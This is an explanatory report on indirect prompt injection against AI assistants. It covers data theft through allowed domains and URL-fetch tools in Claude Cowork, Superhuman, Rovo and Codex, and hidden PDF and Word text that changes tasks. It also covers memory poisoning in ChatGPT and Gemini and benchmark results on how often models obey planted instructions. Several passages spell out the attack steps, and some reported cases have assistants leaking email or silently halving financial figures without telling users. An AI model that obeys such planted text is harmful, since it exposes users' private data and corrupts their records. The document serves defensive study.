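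The advice to keep sensitive files from the agent is useful, because an agent cannot leak a payroll it never had access to. The advice to watch for suspicious actions is much weaker, because the user could not see the planted text in the Word document, and the upload was one of several commands in a job the user had requested.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that users are not a reliable safeguard. People using Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, and Anthropic concluded that they paid less attention to each request as the number grew. It argues that office workers shouldn't have to judge computer commands, and that administrators should set a fixed boundary instead. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send out secret credentials.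 The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The instructions came through the user, so this was not an indirect attack. But the employee could read the prompt and still misjudged it, so an office worker has little chance of catching instructions they can't see.

Anthropic has kept its warnings alongside the technical fix. In *Use Claude Cowork safely*, as it stood in October 2026, the company tells users that they "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude" on their behalf. It says it trains Claude to refuse malicious instructions, scans untrusted content and requires permission before Claude permanently deletes a file, but that the chance of an attack is still not zero. It also tells users not to expect to check every command. Some responsibility is reasonable because users control which folders they connect, but they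 could not have known that Anthropic's own address would accept a file for someone else's account.

### Allowed addresses that accept data from anyone

Two days before Willison wrote about the Cowork attack, PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* described a similar failure in Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant. The user asked for a summary of recent mail, which included an unopened message containing planted instructions. The assistant followed them and put the contents of other emails into the address of an image, as in the attack on Notion's hiring tracker.

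Superhuman's content security policy, the browser's list of approved sites, allowed Google's document domain. That domain also hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form and collect submissions, so the browser's request delivered the emails to the attacker's form. PromptArmor obtained the full text of several emails containing financial, legal and medical information. In another test, a single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

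Superhuman acknowledged the report on the evening of Friday 5 December 2025, switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and deployed its first repair on Tuesday. Further repairs followed until 11 January, the day before publication. PromptArmor ranked this response in the top percentile of those it had seen for AI flaws. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* describes how OpenAI's Codex agent could also leak emails to a Google form. PromptArmor reported the flaw to OpenAI in April 2026, and OpenAI has since fixed it.

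Willison has recorded other lists with bad entries. The default list of allowed sites for the browser in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, included one where anyone can set up a page and log the requests sent to it. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, still trusted a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received data about sales leads. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork made a similar mistake with email. Its agent could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and these could contain external images that leaked data when the user opened the message.

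A list of allowed addresses therefore protects data only if none of them can store, log or forward it for an outsider, which is hard to guarantee. A large, reputable domain may be a poor choice because it hosts many services and accepts material from the public. An approved address can also become unsafe later if its owner adds a feature or lets the registration lapse. A list still helps because it stops attackers from using their own servers, but someone has to examine what each address can do.

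Anthropic's fix solves this problem only for its own address. Rehberger warned that other entries on Claude's default list might allow similar thefts. The list was meant for downloading software and included GitHub, where programmers also publish files. Checking Anthropic credentials cannot show whether a request to another company's service is a download or a theft.

### Rovo with web search switched off

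Superhuman's list was also limited because it controlled what the browser could load but not what the assistant could open. The assistant had a web tool for answering questions about current events, and PromptArmor found that planted text could make it open any address, with private email attached. Removing Google's domain from the list would not have blocked this route.

Rovo had the same weakness. It works across Atlassian's products, including Jira, where teams track tasks as tickets, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents, and can also read connected services such as Slack and Google Workspace. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploaded a document called "Backlog Guide" and asked Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, as the task required. It then followed instructions hidden in the guide, added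 what it had found to an attacker's web address and opened it. The tickets and documents appeared in the attacker's server logs. A user who returned to the chat later would have seen only sensible suggestions for the tickets.

The organisation had disabled web search for all its users, but the setting removed only the search and left the tool for opening search results. That tool would open an address even if the model had just composed it, so Rovo could still contact outside websites. An administrator could easily assume that the setting prevented this. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Atlassian's page about the setting does not say whether it covers such requests.

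Other vendors do check where an address came from. Notion now asks the user before an agent opens an address the agent has generated, and Claude's web-fetch tool refuses to open such addresses. But Claude's tool also followed links on pages it had already opened, and in July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following those links.

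PromptArmor calls the Rovo attack zero-click because Rovo sent the data without asking for approval. The Hacker News objects that the victim still had to give Rovo the malicious file and make a request. In this respect, the attack is closer to the Notion cases than to EchoLeak.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and received an acknowledgement with a case number. It wrote again on 4 June and 29 July but got no further reply. When it published its findings on 5 August, it said Rovo was still vulnerable. Three days later, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix. Without a response from Atlassian, the only source for the claim about the web search setting is PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI vendors. PromptArmor's server logs are good evidence that data left Rovo, but nobody has independently reproduced the attack with web search disabled.

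Another security firm, Varonis, found a separate way to make Rovo send out private data. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, describes a malicious link that put the attacker's instructions directly into the chat. Rovo's web research agent could then send the data out. Atlassian fixed that flaw on 8 July and paid a $6,000 reward, but PromptArmor described the document attack as still working almost a month later.

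### A separate setting for each way out

Administrators can go further than turning off web search by blocking Rovo for a particular Atlassian app, and some Enterprise customers can restrict it to certain groups of users. But on a site with several Jira apps, Rovo's chat and search stay available until the administrator has blocked Rovo for all of them. Mascellino reports that Varonis advises companies to disable browsing agents they don't need and to keep legal, personnel and financial material out of Rovo's reach.

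Blocking Rovo's tool for opening URLs might not be enough to prevent data theft, because Rovo also displays images from external URLs. PromptArmor identified this as a second way for data to leave but did not demonstrate a complete theft through it.

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warns that the network restrictions do not apply to web search, web fetch or connected tools, including the extension that lets Claude use the Chrome browser. Web search and the Chrome extension can each be switched off separately. An administrator who blocks all network access for Cowork's code therefore blocks only one of several routes by which data can leave.

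The documentation is not entirely consistent, though. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that the organisation's network settings do govern web fetches when Cowork runs on a user's own computer. An administrator who relies on this would have to test it. The logs may not reveal a problem because, as Anthropic warns, a theft through a permitted tool looks like a successful, authorised request.

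## Documents that change an assistant's task or its memory

The attacks on Cowork and Rovo sent data out. Planted text can also change what an assistant works on or remembers without any data leaving. Howard's algebra quiz of November 2026 is a harmless example, useful because the extra work was so ordinary.

### A sixth problem in a five-problem quiz

Howard made two versions of a high-school algebra quiz that looked the same in print, with five problems, an example marked as ungraded and an optional challenge. The text layer of the second version also contained a sixth problem (a routine quadratic equation) and several odder additions. One was an instruction for any AI solving the quiz to identify its maker and version, another involved a cryptographic signature, and a third came from *The Shining*. The text layer also reversed the order of two of the visible problems.

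Claude and Codex each received both versions of the quiz, once each and in a fresh session every time, with the same neutral request for a complete worked answer sheet. Both solved the five problems and the challenge in the unaltered quiz, and with the altered one they solved the sixth problem too. Neither complied with the signature request, repeated the line from *The Shining* or visibly answered the question about its identity. Claude noted that the sixth problem was missing from the printed page and said it had included the problem for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to an AI as "document content, not instructions", but it still solved the sixth problem.

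Both models had therefore detected the hidden text and did not follow the parts that looked like commands. They probably solved the equation because it looked like an ordinary quiz question. Solving it broke no rule, and both answers were correct, but the equation had added an item to the user's task that the user could not see.

The models could have solved the five printed problems and asked about the sixth, though arguably they did nothing wrong, since the user asked for a complete answer sheet and both mentioned the hidden text. But mentioning it protects users only if they read the note in time. If a purchasing manager told an agent to order every item on a supplier's list, an invisible line could add an item in the same way, and the order might go out before anyone read the agent's note.

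Howard acknowledges that four answer sheets are too few to estimate a failure rate, and did not control how either assistant processed the PDF. The result is still convincing for its size because neither assistant added a sixth problem to the unaltered quiz.

### Where the user's task ends

Researchers define the limits of a task differently. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a benchmark for agents on supercomputers, calls an agent hijacked when something it reads makes it act outside its assigned task, even if the user's account permits every action. In its example, a user asks an agent why a job failed in one project, and a poisoned log leads the agent to read another project's files. The operating system has no record of the user's request, so its records may show only permitted activity.

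*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines task drift more narrowly, as an unauthorised change in the agent's overall goal. A research agent that starts sending emails when it should be reading papers has drifted, but a programming agent that updates a related library while fixing a login fault has only refined its task. The quiz is not drift by this definition, because both assistants were still answering a quiz. Whether it counts as hijacking depends on whether the assigned task was the printed page or everything in the file.

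Håkon Måløy's self-copying Word document is a clearer case. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* reports that Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report without telling the user about either the change or the copied text. The planted text presented the copying as a way to track sources and keep the document readable, much as the PDF in the Notion attack presented a theft as company business. The user still received a report, so the task appeared complete.

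The published cases support three separate claims, and each needs different evidence. To show that planted text slanted an answer, as in Keuper's tests of paper reviews, a researcher has to compare that answer with the one for a clean copy. To show that the text enlarged or replaced a task, the researcher has to find work that the user did not request. To show that it affected later sessions, the researcher has to find its effect in a new conversation that does not include the original document.

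These attacks don't change the model's weights or trained values, so it still behaves normally for anyone whose input does not contain the planted text. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition* uses a different term, agentic misalignment, for an agent that generates a new objective itself, whereas in a document attack the objective comes from the attacker.

### False memories from a summary

In 2024, Johann Rehberger showed that a document could write to ChatGPT's memory, the notes it stores about the user. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, each instruction in the document became a saved memory, and ChatGPT used these memories in a new conversation. Techzine reports that Google and other developers then restricted what could be saved.

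Gemini generally did not use sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while processing untrusted content. In February 2025 Rehberger got around this restriction by delaying the save, as described in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. The user uploaded a document and asked for a summary. Text planted in the document made Gemini's summary include a condition for saving certain facts, and an ordinary reply from the user would meet that condition. When the user replied, Gemini treated the save as the user's own request. It stored a false nickname for the user, an age of 102 and a belief that the earth is flat.

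Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact. The likelihood rating was reasonable at the time because only paying subscribers had the feature, the condition was visible in the summary, and Gemini displayed a notice with a link whenever it saved a memory. Rehberger objected that the effect on an individual user could still be significant. A false payment contact, for example, would be more serious than a trivial error such as a false nickname.

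Google has since begun checking whether the user asked for an action before Gemini uses certain tools, according to Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini*. The security firm SafeBreach (2026) got around this check with messages from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, which Gemini reads as phone notifications. The messages contained a planted request, either in a language the victim did not know or in a link that Gemini did not read aloud, followed by an innocent question. When the user answered "yes" to the question, Gemini took it as consent to both. Among other things, this let the researchers write to Gemini's long-term memory again.

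Google fixed that flaw too, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used it outside research. But Kaspersky points out that Gemini's memory is shared across every device on an account, so a message sent to a phone could affect an agent that handles company email on a laptop. This makes Google's 2025 rating of low impact harder to defend. Writing for Google in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

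Rehberger also found a way to write false memories into Microsoft 365 Copilot. He reported it in 2025, and according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Microsoft has patched it.

### What memory and shared files add

Without memory, an attack has to succeed while the document is in the model's input, but instructions saved to memory can take effect later. In *ZombieAgent*, from the security firm Radware, a user shared a file with ChatGPT once, and the planted text became a rule in its memory. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering any question, even in a new chat. The task in the demonstration was to steal data, but the rule could have served another purpose. Radware reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

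A stored note may also influence an assistant more than the same words in a stranger's file. *Bad Memory* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a University of Washington study of agents that keep their memory and standing instructions in files. Planted text that was already in those files succeeded where text from outside failed. The attacker still has to get the text into the files, but once it is there, a filter that checks only incoming documents would miss it.

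A memory belongs to one account, but Måløy's altered report passed its hidden text to whoever worked on it next. Clearing Copilot's memory would not remove the text from the shared files.

### Businesses that plant recommendations

Outside the laboratory, businesses have tried to write to assistants' memories. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic contained 50 distinct prompts meant to make assistants remember a company favourably. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor, in fields such as finance, health and legal services. Free tools for doing this were marketed as a way to appear more often in AI answers.

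Most of these prompts were in links behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI", not in documents. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The model received this text as the user's own message, so a defence that gives less authority to documents would not help. A user could, however, notice the wording in the link or the chat box.

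Microsoft's findings show that companies want this kind of influence, but not whether they get it. Microsoft did not measure how many of the prompts worked, and its examples of harm, such as a finance chief choosing a supplier on biased advice, are hypothetical. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in Copilot. A successful prompt would combine two kinds of goal change, since the stored note would keep slanting later answers.

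### How often a document can plant a memory

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured attacks that use documents to plant false memories. They paired realistic documents, such as news articles, legal filings and patents, with memories an attacker might want to plant: 500 false preferences or beliefs and 200 false rules for an agent's actions. One language model proposed wordings for the attack and another criticised the failures, until they had a template that worked across many documents. The attacker had no access to the model's weights, the user's memories or the later conversation.

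The table gives results for assistants that save memories themselves. The last column shows how often the agent acted on a false rule once the rule was in its input. To measure this, the researchers put false rules into memory and gave the agent a related task.

| Model | False preference or belief saved | False rule saved | Rule affected a related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 97% | 83% |
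| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 7% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 67% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 81% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 89% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a false rule but acted on most of those it was given, which suggests that much of its protection came from refusing to save them. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the researchers arranged its documents and tools as Anthropic or Google would. Most of the rates fell when a separate program decided what to save.

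A planted memory had little effect on unrelated work. Attacks that tried to plant a false preference or belief through a document changed the assistant's answer in 41% to 74% of tests with a related question and in at most 1% with an unrelated one. An attacker therefore has to guess what the user will ask about, which is easy if the document concerns the user's job.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 planted the memory on each. They had chosen attacks that already worked, so the result confirms that the method works on real products but doesn't show how often attacks succeed in general.

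The attack's wording mattered a great deal. A simpler attack, a fake customer review at the end of the document, made GPT-5.5 save the false preference or belief only 4% of the time. A vendor that tests only with crude examples could wrongly conclude that its product is safe.

### Safeguards on what an assistant remembers

Pulipaka and colleagues found that simply telling GPT-5.5 not to form memories from outside documents barely helped, and the model still saved 95% of the false preferences and beliefs. An optimised instruction cut the rate to 6% for Kimi K2.6, but the rate rose to 65% after the attacker adapted. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero even then.

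Other safeguards work outside the model. Rehberger recommends that an assistant get the user's explicit confirmation before it saves anything. SafeBreach's attack shows that a "yes" in the chat is not enough, because the user may be answering a different question. A useful confirmation would have to display the exact note to be saved and the document it came from.

An application that marks each memory as coming from the user or from outside can refuse to let an outside memory trigger a payment, even after the note has been saved. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that this label records how a memory arrived, not whether it is true. A strict rule will therefore sometimes block correct information, such as an email about a supplier's real change of bank account.

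Motwani (2026) measured this in *Ask, Forget, Repair*. Six recent models acted as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions, handling details such as suppliers' bank accounts, and each faced 150 planted memories. Motwani compared no defence, source labels that the model could see but ignore, and the same labels with rules enforced by ordinary software. Under the enforced rules, the assistant could not act on a memory from an outside source unless a simulated user approved it, and this user wrongly approved one planted detail in ten. The table shows how many of the planted memories later caused a wrong action.

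| Model | No defence | Labels only | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were almost enough for four of the models, but a company cannot rely on that because its vendor may replace the model. Even with the enforced rules, Llama's figure rose to 15% if the user approved half of the bad requests, because Llama proposed the planted detail every time and left the decision to the user.

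With no attacker present, the enforced rules reduced the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user from between 89% and 100%, depending on the model, to 86% for every model. The user had to answer one question or give one confirmation for each genuine outside detail, which the application then stored as the user's own statement. This is a small burden, but a real user may not know the right answer, or may check it against the same fraudulent email.

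The planted texts in this test were simple and did not adapt to the defences, so the figures for no defence and for labels alone are probably too low. Even among these simple texts, polite wording worked better than commands. The five models other than Llama saved something from only 34 of 290 documents that used commands, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 alone saved something from 33 of 50 politely worded ones.

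Trust labels also have to stay accurate when applications merge notes on the same topic to save space. In the version without enforced rules, a merged note took the lowest trust level among its parts. The user's own answer therefore became untrusted when merged with less trusted notes, and the more careful models prompted the user for it again. The enforced rules prevented this by keeping the user's statements separate.

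Setting memories to expire limits how long a planted one can affect the assistant. Motwani's system deleted memories from outside sources after 20 sessions unless the user had confirmed them. But it also deleted genuine details, and it doesn't stop an attack that succeeds within those 20 sessions.

Microsoft has adopted some of these safeguards. According to a June post (Microsoft, 2026), Microsoft 365 Copilot removes suspected planted instructions before saving a memory and checks each explicit save against what the user intended. It also records memory changes in a log that a company's security staff can search. The intent check resembles the one SafeBreach bypassed in Gemini, and Microsoft gives no test results for it. Microsoft also says every memory should carry a record of its origin, but presents this as future work.

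A record of sources matters most when a company discovers a malicious document and wants to undo its effects. In Motwani's test, withdrawing the malicious documents at the end of a run left 67% to 93% of the saved planted memories in place when the application had kept no such record. With source labels, none remained. Motwani did not count how many genuine memories were also lost.

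## How often current models obey planted instructions: the Gray Swan benchmark

Source labels and approval rules limit the damage after a document has deceived a model. Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions, and some now publish how often the training fails. The broadest comparison between developers comes from Gray Swan, a security company that offers prizes for attacks on AI agents and builds a test from the successful ones.

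### Training, written rules and classifiers

In 2024 Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks the sources of text in a model's input. The developer's standing instructions rank highest, followed by the user's requests, then text from tools and documents. The model is trained to ignore a lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one.

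The ranking helps only if the model can tell where each piece of text came from. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites two later training methods that address this, StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ separates the request from the document with reserved markers, removes any imitations of them from the document, and trains the model to ignore instructions in the document. Removing imitations matters because forged markers made GPT-4o much more likely to obey hidden text when it reviewed papers in Collu and colleagues' study. SecAlign gives the model pairs of answers to an input containing planted instructions and trains it to prefer the answer that serves the user.

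A developer can also write the rule into the agent's standing instructions. Reflection AI, a developer of open models, does this in its agent software with a short policy that a tool's output may supply a value, such as a file path, but may not give the agent anything new to do. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 11 models with and without the policy on two sets of simulated tasks. In each attack, something the agent read, such as an email, contained a message made to look as if it came from the user, requesting an extra action. The table shows how often six of the models carried out that action.

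| Model | MirrorDojo, no policy | MirrorDojo, policy | MirrorDyn, no policy | MirrorDyn, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

Without an attack, the policy changed the share of tasks these models completed by about five percentage points at most, and sometimes raised it. But every attack used the same message, which nobody revised when it failed. In Pulipaka and colleagues' memory tests, a written rule that had protected Kimi K2.6 lost most of its effect once the attacker adapted to it. Reflection AI also had Gray Swan attack Reflection's model, Beam, with a program that keeps trying new wordings. Individual attempts rarely worked,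 but in most scenarios the program could find one that did if it kept trying.

Classifiers add protection outside the model. Anthropic describes two in its *System Card* (2026), the document of test results published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its "prompt injection probes" inspect what each tool returns and flag suspicious text before the model acts on it. In "auto mode", now the default in Claude Code, a second classifier examines the actions the model proposes and blocks dangerous ones.

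Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. Aim Labs got past three protections in Copilot by working on them one at a time, so the number of layers is weak evidence of security. Anthropic's two layers do at least check different things, so a planted instruction worded innocently enough to pass the probes must still produce an action that the second classifier allows.

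### A public competition

In late 2025 Gray Swan held a contest for indirect attacks only. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by writing planted text for 13 models in 41 simulated scenarios. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The company's earlier contest, the subject of *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), had included attacks by the user, such as talking an assistant into disclosing another patient's medical records.

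In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the mailbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, and the user sees nothing odd in the answer. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the answer revealed that action.

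This requirement makes the contest more relevant to summaries than most tests of agents are, because a person who relies on a summary sees only the final answer. An attack would usually not count as successful if the model obeyed the planted text but mentioned it to the user.

Some attacks worked on every model. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and on Opus 4.5 in 13. The model Meta entered did worse than the Claude and GPT models despite its specialised training with SecAlign.

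More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a difficult science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Across all the models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically non-significant correlation between science scores and resistance. They conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than general ability.

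These rates do not estimate the danger to an ordinary user. The participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger who emails a PDF to a company usually has neither advantage. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off their additional filters, so the contest tested models rather than finished products. However, the rates include many exploratory attempts that a serious attacker would discard.

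Anthropic proposed the contest and advised on its design, and its models did best. But Gray Swan ran the contest and hid the models' names, so participants could not easily favour one company's models when choosing which to attack.

The researchers also tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, but none that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker whose instructions work on the most resistant model therefore doesn't need to know which assistant a document's recipient uses.

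### The benchmark of September 2026

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times and builds a benchmark from the results. The version in Anthropic's September system card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and the tests used Fable, the publicly available version. The table shows how likely an attacker was to succeed at least once within a given number of attempts.

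| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. If the attempts were independent, the 24% to 53% range would mean roughly 2% to 5% per attempt.

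Testing conditions differed between developers. The Claude models ran without the prompt injection probes but with Anthropic's usual classifiers against misuse in hacking and biology. Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public services, which, as Anthropic understands it, may include extra protection. These differences could account for a small gap between two developers, but probably not for the gap between 1% and 24%.

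Anthropic also left out models that contestants had attacked directly, because the benchmark contains attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means the models in the table faced attacks written for other models. A determined attacker would tailor the attack to the target model.

The score depends heavily on the version of the benchmark. In July, Opus 5 scored 2.0% at 15 attempts and Fable 5 scored 2.8%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September both figures had more than doubled, probably because the test had become harder. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report since July.

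For the same reason, nobody can work out the exact rate of progress from published scores. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Because Fable 5.1 faced different attacks, its rate of 0.7% after ten attempts does not establish a nearly fiftyfold improvement.

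Dziemian and colleagues compared models on the same attacks, which worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The drop probably overstates the progress, because contestants wrote some of those attacks specifically for the older model and none for the newer one.

### An older model behind the newest one

Anthropic warns in the same system card that testing with a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also uses Shade, a Gray Swan attack program that learns from failed attempts. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against the newer ones, with 200 attempts at each. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against each model with extended reasoning on.

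| Model | First attacker, no probes | First attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Fable 5.1 did far worse against the first attacker than Sonnet 5, a smaller model, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Anthropic's anti-hacking classifier can redirect requests to Opus 4.8 when it flags them as risky. Attacks succeeded 9.77% of the time on the requests Opus 4.8 answered, and none succeeded on the 369 requests Fable 5.1 answered itself.

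An earlier test of Opus 4.8 supports this explanation. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested that model in a coding environment, a Shade attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, and in 2.09% with safeguards. These rates are close to those published under Fable 5.1's name.

Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. For now, a safeguard against misuse for hacking can send a user's request to a model that is more likely to obey planted instructions, and users can't tell from the product's name which model read the document. The effect depends on the kind of work. In the main benchmark, Opus 4.8 answered 23% of the requests and was no more likely to obey planted instructions than Fable 5.1.

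All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 also came through the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and obeyed none of the planted instructions. This is impressive but does not prove that Fable 5.1 is immune. The classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the rest may have been easier to resist. Shade had also been trained on earlier Claude models, so Fable 5.1 might do worse against an attacker trained on Fable 5.1 itself.

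The probes cut the first attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, and the stronger attacker's by about the same proportion. But the stronger attacker still found a working attack in 36 of the 40 scenarios with the probes on. The lower success rates therefore offer less protection against an attacker who can keep trying than against one who can try only once.

Anthropic's results were better for web browsing in Claude Cowork. Its testers tried ten attacks in each of 110 environments. Without safeguards, 2.64% succeeded against Fable 5.1, and with auto mode none did. No successes in 1,100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, even if every attempt was independent. The testers had developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, so the result does not show what an attacker could do after practising against auto mode.

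### Newer models and pasted text

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5, and its *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results on every injection test in the document. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that resistance improved for web pages and tools but got worse for text that staff paste into the chat themselves, which matters for summaries. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text among the areas where the model behaves differently from Opus 5.

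The instruction hierarchy may explain this. If a purchasing manager copies a supplier's proposal into the chat box, the text arrives in the user's message, which ranks above anything a tool returns. The model then has only the wording to distinguish what the manager wrote from what the supplier wrote. A user who pastes a document instead of letting the assistant open it may lose some of the protection Anthropic has measured.

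Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5, released in October, also became much better at ignoring hidden commands, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026). This matters because companies use small models for quick, repetitive work, which can include reading many documents.

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% against indirect attacks and 99.99% against direct ones. Taken at face value, the model failed nearly 3% of the indirect tests. This can't be compared with Fable 5.1's 0.1%, because the two companies used different sets of attacks. A single percentage also doesn't show how quickly resistance falls over repeated attempts. VentureBeat pointed out in early 2026 that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 lacked figures showing this.

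The September results no longer rank the newest models, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer ones since. Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's next model on 11 November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) six days later.

### One file and a thousand readers

Even a 0.1% failure rate matters when one document can reach many assistants. Suppose a supplier sends the same PDF to 1,000 companies, and each company's assistant independently has a 0.1% chance of obeying the text in it. The chance that all of them resist is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the sender has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

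The published 0.1% is rounded. Anthropic's detailed figures show five successes in 7,124 trials, or 0.07%. At that rate, the sender's chance would fall to about 50%. With so few successes, a second run of the same test could easily produce three or eight.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. If all 1,000 companies use the same model, their assistants will tend to react to the same text in the same way. When Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models and repeated them on the same models, at least half worked again. An average of 0.1% may therefore combine many texts that almost never work with a few that work about half the time.

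This makes complete failure more likely than the calculation suggests if the sender picks a text at random. It also greatly improves the prospects of a sender who tests documents first. Anyone can open an account with the same assistant, try different versions of a document and send only the one that worked. That document's success rate could be far above the benchmark's average. Rehberger found a reliable attack on Claude's file uploads in much this way.

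None of these tests isolates PDF summarising. The benchmark's scenarios cover programming, using tools and operating a computer screen. They don't compare a PDF's text layer with its rendered page or vary how an ingestion pipeline extracts the text. The results closest to PDF summarising are for tool use, where Fable 5.1's rate was 0.0% after 15 attempts. Its worst rate was 4.1%, for operating a screen.

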